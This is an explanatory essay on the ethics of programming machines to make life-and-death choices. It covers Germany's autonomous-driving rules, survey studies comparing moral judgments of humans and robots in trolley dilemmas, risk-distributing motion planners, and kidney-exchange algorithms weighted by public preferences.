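Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the commission's results. The legal rule on dilemmas came later, in the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), which parliament passed that year. The law requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system, but the clause on that system covers only part of what the commission had discussed.

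| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | The law's clause on accident avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| People or property? | People first | Human life has the highest priority |
| May personal features count? | Strictly prohibited | No weighting by personal features when lives are at risk |
| May a car aim to reduce harm overall? | May be justifiable | The system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage |
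| May it sacrifice one person to save several? | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
| Should it minimise deaths among people already in danger? | No consensus | Not mentioned |
| Passengers or uninvolved people? | Two principles that can conflict | Not mentioned |

The German government said it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list would be incomplete. It wanted a general rule to limit what programmers could do, and it linked that rule to the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The number of people in danger is not a personal feature, so the clause itself does not stop a car from considering it, although the constitution might.

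Both the bill and the law now in force require a car in difficulty to put itself into a "minimal-risk state". The bill defined this as the state that gives the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. The current wording, which appears in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, adds the car's occupants and lists them first. It does not rank the groups, however, so it does not determine which to protect when making one safer endangers another.

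The ban on weighing personal features is still in force in 2026 and applies to cars that drive themselves in an approved area without constant human supervision. A regulation by the transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), governs their permits. Germany therefore already allows robotaxis in principle (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). But on 27 April 2026, the licensing authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in the country had a regular operating permit of this kind yet. Companies were running trials under separate test permits, and Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen hoped to launch robotaxis for business customers that year.

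Violations may be hard to detect. Manufacturers have to declare that their cars meet the technical requirements, and the German federal government proposed to rely on that declaration for a transitional period in cases where officials could not yet test a requirement. Inspectors could easily find a line of code that ranked people by age, but they would have more trouble with a program that had learned from examples of human driving to protect children more than adults, because its code might not mention age at all.

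### Should a car favour the young?

The German ban conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine. The two main arguments for that preference have different implications.

One argument for saving a child over a pensioner is that the child would lose more years of life. By the same reasoning, a healthy 40-year-old should take priority over a seriously ill one. Few people would want a car to choose on that basis, and the commission's rules forbid considering physical constitution.

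The other argument is about fairness over a whole life. Everyone who is old has already been young, whereas most people never change sex and many never become rich. Suppose everyone lives to 80 and faces a 10 in a million risk of dying in a crash each year. A rule favouring the young lowers this to 6 for people under 40 and raises it to 14 for everyone else. Over 80 years, the yearly risks add up to 800 in a million with or without the rule, but under the rule more of the deaths come late in life. A newborn therefore has good reason to prefer it. A person who is 60 when the rule takes effect never had the protection in their youth, and their remaining risk rises from 200 to 280 in a million.

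Supporters of the ban can reply that this sacrifices today's older people for a system that is better for others. They can also appeal to dignity, as the commission did, and argue that a machine should not rank people because everyone has the same worth. This doesn't fit easily with medicine, where age sometimes counts. Bonnefon and colleagues list candidates' ages among the factors that kidney-matching programs consider. One possible difference is that a kidney program decides whom to help, while a car that swerves towards an older person kills someone who would otherwise have been safe. That is a good reason not to swerve, but a weaker reason to ignore age when the car is certain to hit one of two people who are both already in its path, which is close to the situation that divided the commission.

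### Weighing expert and public opinion

A government whose experts want one rule and whose citizens want another could use an approach that the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed in 2021, with self-driving cars as their case study. They treat public attitudes as one input to deliberation, in which policymakers also consider moral principles and look for a policy that makes sense of both. Public attitudes get more weight where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and less where there is an ethical consensus. Bonnefon and colleagues draw on this proposal for their scheme, which compares agreement among experts with agreement among laypeople. Their scheme would make the following recommendations for two rules, one on age and one on passengers and pedestrians.

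| Situation | A rule on age | A rule on passengers and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public agree | If both want age ignored, ban its use | Adopt the priority that both support |
| Experts agree, the public is divided | Keep the experts' ban and explain it | Follow the experts and explain the rule to buyers and pedestrians |
| Experts agree, the public firmly disagrees | Find out whether the preference for the young rests on bias. If not, the scheme gives no clear answer | Find out whether people are judging as buyers rather than as citizens. If not, the scheme gives no clear answer |
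| Experts reasonably disagree, the public agrees | Follow the public, even if it favours the young, provided that its view is robust and free of prejudice | Follow the public on the same conditions |

To use the scheme, a government has to know which row applies. For age, that depends on how researchers ask the question. The commission firmly opposed considering age. The Moral Machine's forced choices suggest that the public firmly disagrees, which would put Germany in the third row. But most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted age ignored, which would put Germany in the first row, with no disagreement to resolve. The Moral Machine's slider responses again suggest the third row. None of these studies set out to measure German opinion specifically. Together, they don't justify overturning the ban, because the public preference for considering age isn't consistent across methods.

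The rule on passengers is harder to classify because the commission's own principles conflict. If that conflict counts as reasonable disagreement among experts, public opinion could settle the question, and the public's most common answer was "equal" when researchers offered that option. The ethical opt-out gives a government a stronger practical reason to study opinion about passengers than about age, because a rule on passengers affects every buyer's safety in the car.

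### Who counts as an expert?

The scheme gives a lot of power to whoever picks the experts. Only one member of the German commission held a chair with "ethics" in its name, while at least four were jurists. Its ban on offsetting victims follows a constitutional judgment. The commission called that judgment controversial in both law and ethics, but thought lawmakers should observe it. The members' agreement on the ban is good evidence of what German law permits, but weaker evidence that ethicists in general have settled the question.

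Car companies' experts may have a stake in the answer. A 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues found evidence that they lean further towards saving passengers than the public does. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that these experts may feel a duty to protect their customers. Such a duty is reasonable for a company, but no one in the design department represents pedestrians in the same way. Adding enough industry experts to a panel could turn agreement into disagreement, which under the scheme would hand the decision to the public. Leaving them out could have the opposite effect.

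Philosophers don't have carmakers' financial interests, but their judgments can still depend on things that shouldn't matter. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem in different orders. The order affected their judgments at least as much as it affected those of other academics. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems were just as susceptible, and telling participants to stop and reflect first didn't help. The experiment tested individuals judging short puzzles, whereas the commission's members argued with one another for months. Discussion may correct some of these errors, but it may also let the first example raised influence the whole group.

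These results matter because the scheme lets public preferences decide a question only if they are robust. It would be odd to reject a public view because it changes with the wording of the question but accept an expert view that changes with the order of the examples. A fair version would apply the same checks to both.

Even a robust view might be prejudice. One sign of prejudice is that people drop a preference when they have the option of treating everyone equally, as they did with social status. Another is that only those who benefit from a preference hold it. The preference for the young shows less of this second sign, since older visitors to the Moral Machine shared it, although people can be prejudiced against their own group. Asking people for their reasons and seeing whether they accept what follows from them also helps. Someone who wants to save children because they have more years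 ahead should be willing to rank the sick below the healthy, or find a different reason. Letting experts label a public view as prejudice just because it differs from their own would defeat the purpose, because the public could then never win an argument with them.

### Spreading risk instead of choosing victims

Engineers can avoid some of these questions by having the car manage risk long before a crash becomes unavoidable. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a motion planner designed to distribute risk fairly. They built it to follow the 20 recommendations of an independent expert group that the European Commission formed in 2019 to advise on the ethics of driverless cars.

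In outline, such a planner works like this:

1. It generates many possible paths.
2. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm that the collision would do.
3. It gives each path a cost based on how large those risks are and who bears them.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost and soon repeats the calculation as the traffic changes.

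Geisslinger and colleagues combined five principles. The planner should minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and respect a maximum acceptable risk. A simplified cost function with the first three might be

$$\text{cost} = a \times \text{total risk} + b \times \text{highest risk} + c \times \text{gap}$$

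where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest individual risks, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Consider again the car between the cyclist on its left and the truck on its right, with invented risks:

| Car's position | Cyclist | Passenger | Truck driver | Total | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further left | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Further right | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

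If only the total matters, the car keeps left, because 8 is less than 10. If all three weights are 1, the costs are 19 on the left and 18 on the right, so the car moves right and gives the cyclist more room. Halving $b$ and $c$ changes the costs to 13.5 on the left and 14 on the right, so the car goes left again, but nothing in the mathematics makes one set of weights correct.

The other two principles need numbers as well. A maximum acceptable risk of 5 would rule out the left position whatever the weights were. Somebody also has to decide how much protection a person loses by breaking a traffic rule. If the cyclist had just ridden through a red light, a planner might count the cyclist's risk at half its value, which would send the car left if all three weights were 1.

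Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Simulations like these can show who bears the risk under a given set of weights. But they are only as good as their estimates of probability and harm, and they can't establish that a trade-off is justified.

A planner of this kind fits the German rules better than one that picks victims, since it doesn't require information about anyone's sex or status. Age can still affect its estimate of harm. Older pedestrians are more likely to die when a car hits them at a given speed, so a planner that accounted for this would give them extra room. Treating everyone identically would leave them with a higher chance of dying. The German ban was meant to stop cars from valuing some lives less than others, and it is debatable whether it should also stop them from adjusting for how easily a person is hurt.

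The commission also set the condition that a program should reduce everyone's risk equally. Moving right in the example lowers the cyclist's risk from 6 to 3 but raises the passenger's from 1 to 5, so it fails this condition if the baseline is the left position. It might pass if the baseline is a human driver who would have put both at a risk of 10, although their risks would still not fall by the same amount.

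"Treat them equally" is a much more useful answer here than in the Moral Machine, because a planner can give equal weight to a unit of risk to a passenger and a unit of risk to a pedestrian. Public opinion could also help set the other weights, and Krügel and Uhl come close to asking about them directly in their lane task.

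## Do people want a machine to choose as a person would?

In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do. They could have asked about a human driver instead, and engineers could then have programmed cars to match the answers. That approach assumes a machine is aligned when it does what people think a human in its place should do. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), much alignment research makes this assumption.

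Assuming that people want a machine to choose as a person would is convenient, because people have far more practice at judging one another than at judging robots. Because this assumption is about what people want, researchers can test it. They describe the same dilemma to different groups, change only whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and compare the answers.

### The repairman and the repair robot

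Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first such comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 people. They moved the trolley problem to a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Depending on the participant, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is at a control switch and can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a single miner.

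In the second experiment, participants learned what the repairman or robot had done. They said whether the action was morally wrong and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved, from 0 to 100. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle repeated the comparison with 199 people and a revised story in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect.

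| | Repairman diverts train | Repairman does nothing | Robot diverts train | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 story: share calling it wrong | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| 2015 story: average blame | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Revised story: share calling it wrong | 39% | 14% | 33% | 18% |

In the 2015 study, people judged the repairman more harshly than the robot for diverting the train, but judged the robot more harshly for doing nothing. More people thought it was wrong for the robot to do nothing than to divert the train, yet the robot received more blame on average for diverting it. A company that wanted the fewest people to call its robot's choice wrong would therefore have it divert the train, while one that wanted to minimise blame would have it do nothing.

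With the revised story, the difference between human and robot largely disappeared, for blame as well as wrongness. This may be because the victim was used as a means, but Scheutz and Malle point out that the new story, unlike the old one, also stressed that the four miners could be saved. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which people expected different things of humans and robots when the victim was used as a means.

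Other attempts to repeat the 2015 result have had mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), describes an early study by Takanori Komatsu in which neither the agent nor its choice affected how wrong Japanese participants judged the action to be. In 2021, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found a similar difference in Japan and the United States, with people blaming a robot more than a human for failing to step in. But PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports that in Zhang and Wu's own trolley experiment, people judged an AI's action less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used stories about driving, medicine and the military, and found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it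 was a machine.

The most informative evidence is probably a set of thirteen studies that Malle's group published in 2025. As Chen and Xie summarise them, people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like the mine dilemma, but they blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. So the 2015 finding about blame for inaction has held up better than the idea that people want robots to act differently from humans.

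*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Mager and Scheutz, 2019) separates norms from blame more clearly. Participants judged a human drone pilot and two artificial agents, each deciding whether to launch a military missile strike. More than 80 percent thought the agent should launch, whichever agent it was. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they were less inclined to see a machine as part of a social structure, such as the chain of command that can justify a pilot's decision.

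### What happens when people hear about the programmers

A real robot would act as it does because of choices that engineers made beforehand, although the one in the mine story seems to decide for itself. Chen and Xie wanted to know whether mentioning those choices would change people's judgments. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each person read one of four versions of the story (about 250 people per version) and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether diverting the train was morally permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

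| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot, with no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot without programmers, but this doesn't show that people hold both to the same standard. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from about 2 points less support for diverting for the robot to 13 points more.

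Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect. Support for diverting the train was lower than for the robot whose programmers went unmentioned, by 10.4 percentage points when people were asked what the programmed robot should do and by 13.4 points when they were asked what the engineers should program it to do. If the mention made no difference, a gap of at least 13.4 points would arise by chance in about one in a thousand studies.

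The most direct test of the assumption compares the repairman with the engineers, but the evidence from it is weaker. The gap in "should" answers is 7.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 times in 100. The usual threshold is fewer than 5, and this was one of ten such comparisons in the study. The engineers and the robot they programmed differ by only 3 points. Chen and Xie conclude that people may hold designers to a separate standard. A simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well, which is that people become more reluctant to sacrifice the one miner whenever something reminds them that somebody planned the sacrifice.

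In every version, at least about two thirds of people wanted the train diverted, so an engineer who followed the majority would build the same robot whichever version the survey used. A drop of 13 points matters more when opinion is more evenly split. If 55 percent wanted a robot to do something, the same drop would leave 42 percent, a minority.

Some people also answered the two questions differently. Of the 333 who said that diverting the train was impermissible, 89 still said that the agent should do it. Asking only one of the questions would not have revealed this. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma people can see an act as both the best available and a violation of a rule against killing.

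### Why planning might make a difference

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a single tragic choice into a standing rule, and people may dislike the rule more than the choice. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

Participants also explained their answers, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations by theme. The objection that a robot should not make life-and-death decisions appeared in 7.6 percent of answers about the robot without programmers, 12.4 percent of those about the programmed robot, and 5.6 percent of those about the engineers. The group that judged the engineers supported diverting the train least, but it also raised this objection least often, so the objection can't explain the whole effect unless many people felt it without writing it down. Participants said that diverting the train was active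 killing in 12.0 percent of answers about the engineers, compared with 7.2 percent for each robot.

A further experiment could test whether the problem is the rule or the machine by giving human repairmen a written company rule for runaway trains. If support for diverting the train fell for them too, and not only for robots, the rule would be the problem.

An aversion to rules would conflict with the German ethics commission's argument that a decision is easier to justify if it is made before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose each of the five miners is equally likely to be the one on the side rail. Without a rule to divert the train, each has a 4 in 5 chance of dying in such an accident, and with the rule the chance is 1 in 5. Before their shift starts, all five therefore have reason to want the rule. The participants gave only two yes-or-no answers, so it is unclear whether they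 considered this. They may not have, since the story had already put everyone in place. Or they may have thought that killing the man on the side rail is wrong even if he would have agreed to the rule that morning.

### Three standards for a machine

Gabriel lists targets for what a machine should take from people, ranging from instructions to values. Chen and Xie also ask whose conduct people should have in mind when they say what they want. They distinguish the norms for a human in a given situation from those for a machine in the same situation and those for a person who designs the machine.

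The human standard is familiar, and applying it to machines makes sense from the victim's point of view, since the miner on the side rail dies whether a person or a robot throws the switch. But human norms make allowances for human limits and attachments. People forgive a bystander who freezes, and most would forgive a father who saved his own child first. There is no obvious reason to build either behaviour into a robot.

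Those differences are the best argument for a separate machine standard. A machine doesn't panic, has no children, and may be able to work out consequences faster than a person could. But in other dilemmas, people do not always want machines to save the most lives. Chen and Xie describe a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit when distributing scarce resources. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about a rescue. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes this research as finding that human lifeguards could save either without being judged more harshly. No general formula predicts what people want from machines,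 so a machine standard has to come from asking them about each kind of decision.

The designer standard applies to the decision that somebody actually makes. Engineers have time to think, can consult others, and are choosing for every future accident. People may think a robot behaved as a robot should and still be appalled to learn that somebody programmed it to do so. This standard is the most relevant of the three for anyone deciding what to build, but it is also the hardest to ask about. Chen and Xie's story didn't say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples, and people might hold engineers more responsible for a rule than for behaviour the robot learned.

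| Standard | Question | What the survey has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Human | What should the repairman do? | His job and training, how long he has to think, and whether he knows any of the miners |
| Machine | What should the robot do? | What it can detect and predict, how often it is wrong, and whether a human could take over |
| Designer | What should the engineers make the robot do? | Whether the choice covers one mine or all of them, whether they write rules or train the robot, what they know about future victims, and whether they can leave the decision to a human |

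Studies that ask what a machine should do need to include leaving the decision to a human as an explicit option. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. Someone with that view who is asked only whether a robot should divert the train may answer "no" even if they don't think four miners should die.

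### A considered view or a bias?

If people judge machines differently because of something that matters morally, changing that thing should change their judgment. For example, someone who excuses the repairman for freezing because he had only seconds to act should be less forgiving if he had ten minutes. Some evidence suggests that judgments do depend on beliefs about abilities. More than 80 earlier experiments suggested that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) found that people judged machines more as they judge humans when they believed the machines were more able to plan and act.

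Those beliefs can shift for poor reasons, though. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study of real cases, such as software that labelled photos in a racist way. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People tended to blame an AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like, but giving photo software a hobby is not a good reason to hold it responsible. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* reports that people found a traditional robot's moral decisions as acceptable as a human's, but that a robot's appearance affected their judgment.

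If people have considered reasons for judging a robot differently from a person, the difference should also hold when they see both cases together. Scheutz and Malle had every participant judge the repairman and the robot, one after the other. Diverting the train was wrong for the robot according to 33 percent of people who judged it first, but only 24 percent of those who had just judged the repairman. The comparison seems to have made people more lenient towards the robot. That might mean they saw a real difference, or only that being asked a second question about the same accident made them think they should look for one. Judgments of the repairman's inaction changed even more, with 14 percent of people who judged him first calling it wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who had just judged the robot. These figures are rough, with around 50 people per group, but people's views don't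 look settled. A better test would show people both of their answers, ask them to defend any difference, and let them change their minds.

A general prejudice against machines can't explain some of the differences in how people judge humans and machines. Laakasuo notes that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine. Yet they let both human and machine nurses disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. People may want to protect patients from coercion by machines, which would explain both judgments, but a researcher would have to ask them to be sure.

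Even a justified difference in how much we blame humans and machines may not be a guide to what a machine should do. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people react less strongly when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because the human may have meant to. Intent is a good reason to blame a loan officer more than a program. But a woman turned down because of her sex is denied the loan either way, so the bank has just as much reason to stop the program from discriminating.

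## Kidney exchange: turning survey answers into an algorithm's priorities

Computer programs in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands help decide which patients get a kidney from a living donor. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate, but the donor's blood type or the patient's antibodies rule out the transplant. In a kidney exchange, these patient-donor pairs swap donors, so each patient gets a kidney from another pair's donor.

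The simplest trade is a swap between two pairs. Larger trades also work if the donations form a closed loop, or cycle. Exchanges usually cap cycles at two, three or four pairs because surgeons have to do all the transplants at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. A chain starts with somebody who donates without being paired with a patient. The recipient's donor gives to another patient, whose donor gives to a third, and so on.

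The program has to pick a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice, since no donor can give away both kidneys. In symbols, it looks for the largest value of

$$\sum_c w_c x_c$$

where $x_c$ is 1 if the program uses cycle or chain $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_c$ is the value of the transplants in it. If every transplant has a value of 1, the program simply maximises the number of patients who get a kidney. Once cycles can include three pairs, no known method solves every large case quickly, so exchanges use integer programming, a technique for searching through yes-or-no choices without checking every combination.

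There is often more than one way to maximise transplants, as Freedman and colleagues show with three patient-donor pairs. One pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. The other two each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so two people get a kidney and one of the type B patients goes without. The standard program has no rule for choosing between these two patients, so the result depends on details of the software.

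### How committees set priorities

Exchanges can also give some transplants a higher value than others. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the points used before 2016 by two American programs, one run by the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation (APKD) and the other by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant network.

| Reason for priority | APKD | OPTN |
|---|---|---|
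| Donor and patient have no mismatch in key tissue markers | 6 | 200 |
| Patient has antibodies against at least 80% of donors | 10 | 125 |
| Patient has antibodies against 50–79% of donors | 6 | 0 |
| Same transplant centre as the donor | 3 | 25 |
| Same region as the donor | 0 | 25 |
| Patient is 5 or younger | 4 | 100 |
| Patient is 6 to 17 | 2 | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 6 | 150 |

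The two programs used different scales, so points can be compared only within a column. APKD gave more points to a patient with antibodies against most donors than to a former donor, and OPTN did the opposite. APKD also gave slightly more points for being at the donor's transplant centre than for being 17 years old, while OPTN gave four times as many for being 17 as for being at the centre. The cutoffs are also hard to defend. OPTN gave 125 points to a patient who could accept a kidney from 20 percent of donors and the same number to one who could accept only 2 percent, but none to one who could accept 25 percent.

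OPTN has since dealt with that last problem. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* describes new rules, in force since 24 October 2019, that replaced the antibody cutoffs with a sliding scale and added points for hard-to-match blood types.

OPTN designed its program to maximise total points, so points can do more than break ties. The new rules (OPTN, 2019) give every match 100 points before any extras. A match with more than 100 extra points would therefore count for more than two matches with no extra points.

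### From 8,092 choices to eight scores

Freedman and colleagues thought committees set these weights in an ad hoc way and tested a method for getting weights from the public. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

The researchers first asked 100 people to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four features of patients that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 answers in favour of using it and 10 against. Aspects of health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), followed by other health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Having dependents came fourth (18 to 5). The researchers kept only the top three.

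These numbers show what came to people's minds, which isn't the same as what they would accept. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably increased its lead. Only nine people said a criminal record should count, but Freedman and colleagues suggest that many more might have agreed if asked directly. The same could be true of dependents, which later kidney studies did include.

Freedman and colleagues then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values produced eight possible patients. A new group of 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores, setting the most popular patient's score to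 1.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

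On average, people chose the 30-year-olds in 69 percent of the comparisons that included them, the light drinkers in 66 percent and the patients without cancer in 59 percent, so age mattered most and cancer least. The scores imply that people would split about 60 to 40 in favor of a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker if neither had cancer.

The survey recorded only people's choices, so it is unclear why drinking counted for more than cancer. Respondents may have thought that heavy drinkers deserved a kidney less, or expected heavy drinkers to damage the new one. Many respondents probably didn't know the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should be able to ask an expert.

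### Breaking ties

The adapted program uses the scores in three steps:

1. It finds the largest possible number of transplants, counting every patient equally.
2. It rules out every solution with fewer transplants than that.
3. From the remaining solutions, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

In the three-pair example, if the two type B patients are alike except that one is 30 and the other is 70, the 30-year-old gets the kidney. But the program would never reduce the number of transplants to help a favoured patient. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes, such as two patients of one kind with three of another.

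This limit matters a great deal morally. If the program added up the scores, one 30-year-old light drinker without cancer would outweigh seven other people, one from each of the remaining rows of the table, whose scores total only 0.48. Hardly anyone who took the survey would have endorsed that result.

To test the effect of the priorities, the researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Pairs joined and left the pool each day, and half of the planned transplants fell through, since many do in reality. The standard program and the adapted one both matched about 61.7 percent of pairs. The standard program matched every kind of patient at about that rate, but the adapted program matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. The chances of a match rose substantially for patients in the top three rows of the table and fell substantially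 for those in the bottom three.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs with an unfavourable combination of blood types. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor therefore have few possible matches, and the program often has to choose between them. Other pairs are easier to match, and the adapted program matched them about as often as the standard one did, whatever the patient's age or drinking habits. The new priorities could greatly reduce a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of a match if the patient had type O blood, but would barely change it for one with type A blood and a type B donor. The survey hadn't mentioned blood type, so respondents hadn't chosen this result.

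The researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1.000 for the most popular patient down to 0.993 for the least popular, in steps of 0.001. This kept the order but removed the large gaps, and it made very little difference to who got a kidney. Only the order matters when two individual patients tie, but the gaps can matter when larger groups do. For example, with the original scores, the patients in the top and bottom rows beat those in the second and third rows by 1.003 to 0.339. With the nearly equal scores, they lose by 1.993 to 1.997. Either such ties were rare in the simulations or they had little effect overall.

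This is reassuring for anyone who doubts that Bradley–Terry scores measure moral importance, because a program that uses the scores only to break ties needs little more than the right order. It would be much less reassuring for a program like OPTN's, which adds up points across all its matches.

Freedman and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the population, and a real policy would need more than two ages. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, though they doubt that medical training helps much in deciding whether it matters that a patient has small children. They expect their finding about blood types to hold even if a more careful process produces different priorities.

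They also see an advantage in letting people name the relevant features before any choices are made. Most people in the survey did not consider race an acceptable feature, for example, and leaving it out of the descriptions kept the program from learning to use it directly. But subtler biases could remain, for instance if a permitted feature is more common in some groups than others.

### Giving minority views a share

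If the program always follows the pooled order, the 40 percent who preferred the 70-year-old light drinker have no influence on that choice. Freedman addressed this in the follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, using the same survey answers. She estimated how the weights people give to age, drinking and cancer vary across the population, rather than a single set of scores. She took the model from economists, who use it to study how consumers choose between products.

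Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The weights are more like the opinion of a random member of the public than the donor's own. The program still arranges as many transplants as possible and uses the weights only to break ties.

All three programs matched about 62 percent of patients in 50 simulations each. Freedman measured success by each recipient's position in the ranking drawn for that kidney, from 1 for the most preferred kind of patient to 8 for the least. The median was 3.24 for the new program, 3.66 for the one with a single set of scores and 4.06 for the one that treated everybody equally. This measure favored the new program because it used the same random rankings to choose the recipients.

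The program with a single set of scores almost always found a match for the most popular kind of patient. The new program still favoured popular patients, but its results lay between those of the other two programs, so unpopular patients did better than they did with the single set of scores.

Whether this is fairer is debatable. It gives minority views some influence, and no group loses every tie. But two identical patients may get different treatment because the program happened to draw different opinions, and the one who loses may find that harder to accept than losing under a fixed rule. Random draws also give prejudiced opinions their share of influence, unless someone removes those opinions first.

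### Asking the transplant community

OPTN has run its own, much larger project to weigh priorities for organs from deceased donors. It has traditionally sorted patients into categories with hard boundaries. In a 2019 proposal for kidneys, for example, OPTN drew a circle with a radius of 250 nautical miles, and a patient outside the circle could not rank above one inside it, however many extra points they got for being nearby. Under the new approach, continuous distribution, each patient gets a single score, the sum of their points for all the criteria. The weight of a criterion is the maximum number of points a patient can get for it.

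To help choose the weights, OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which asks people to compare criteria two at a time. They say which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone rates urgency as 3 times as important as survival after the transplant and 6 times as important as distance, and survival as twice as important as distance. These answers fit weights of 67 percent for urgency, 22 percent for survival and 11 percent for distance. Real answers are seldom this consistent, so the method looks for the weights that fit them best.

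*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of the lung exercise. Of the 196 participants, 44 percent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 percent were patients or recipients' relatives. They spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Because hospital staff were the largest group, OPTN also calculated a version of the results that gave each of six groups equal weight.

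Priorities differed between the groups OPTN surveyed. The existing lung score gave twice as much weight to a patient's urgency as to survival after the transplant. Hospital staff came closest to this, giving 56 percent to urgency and 44 percent to survival, while the general public nearly reversed it, with 36 and 64 percent. Staff at the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked a patient's past organ donation as the most important criterion, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

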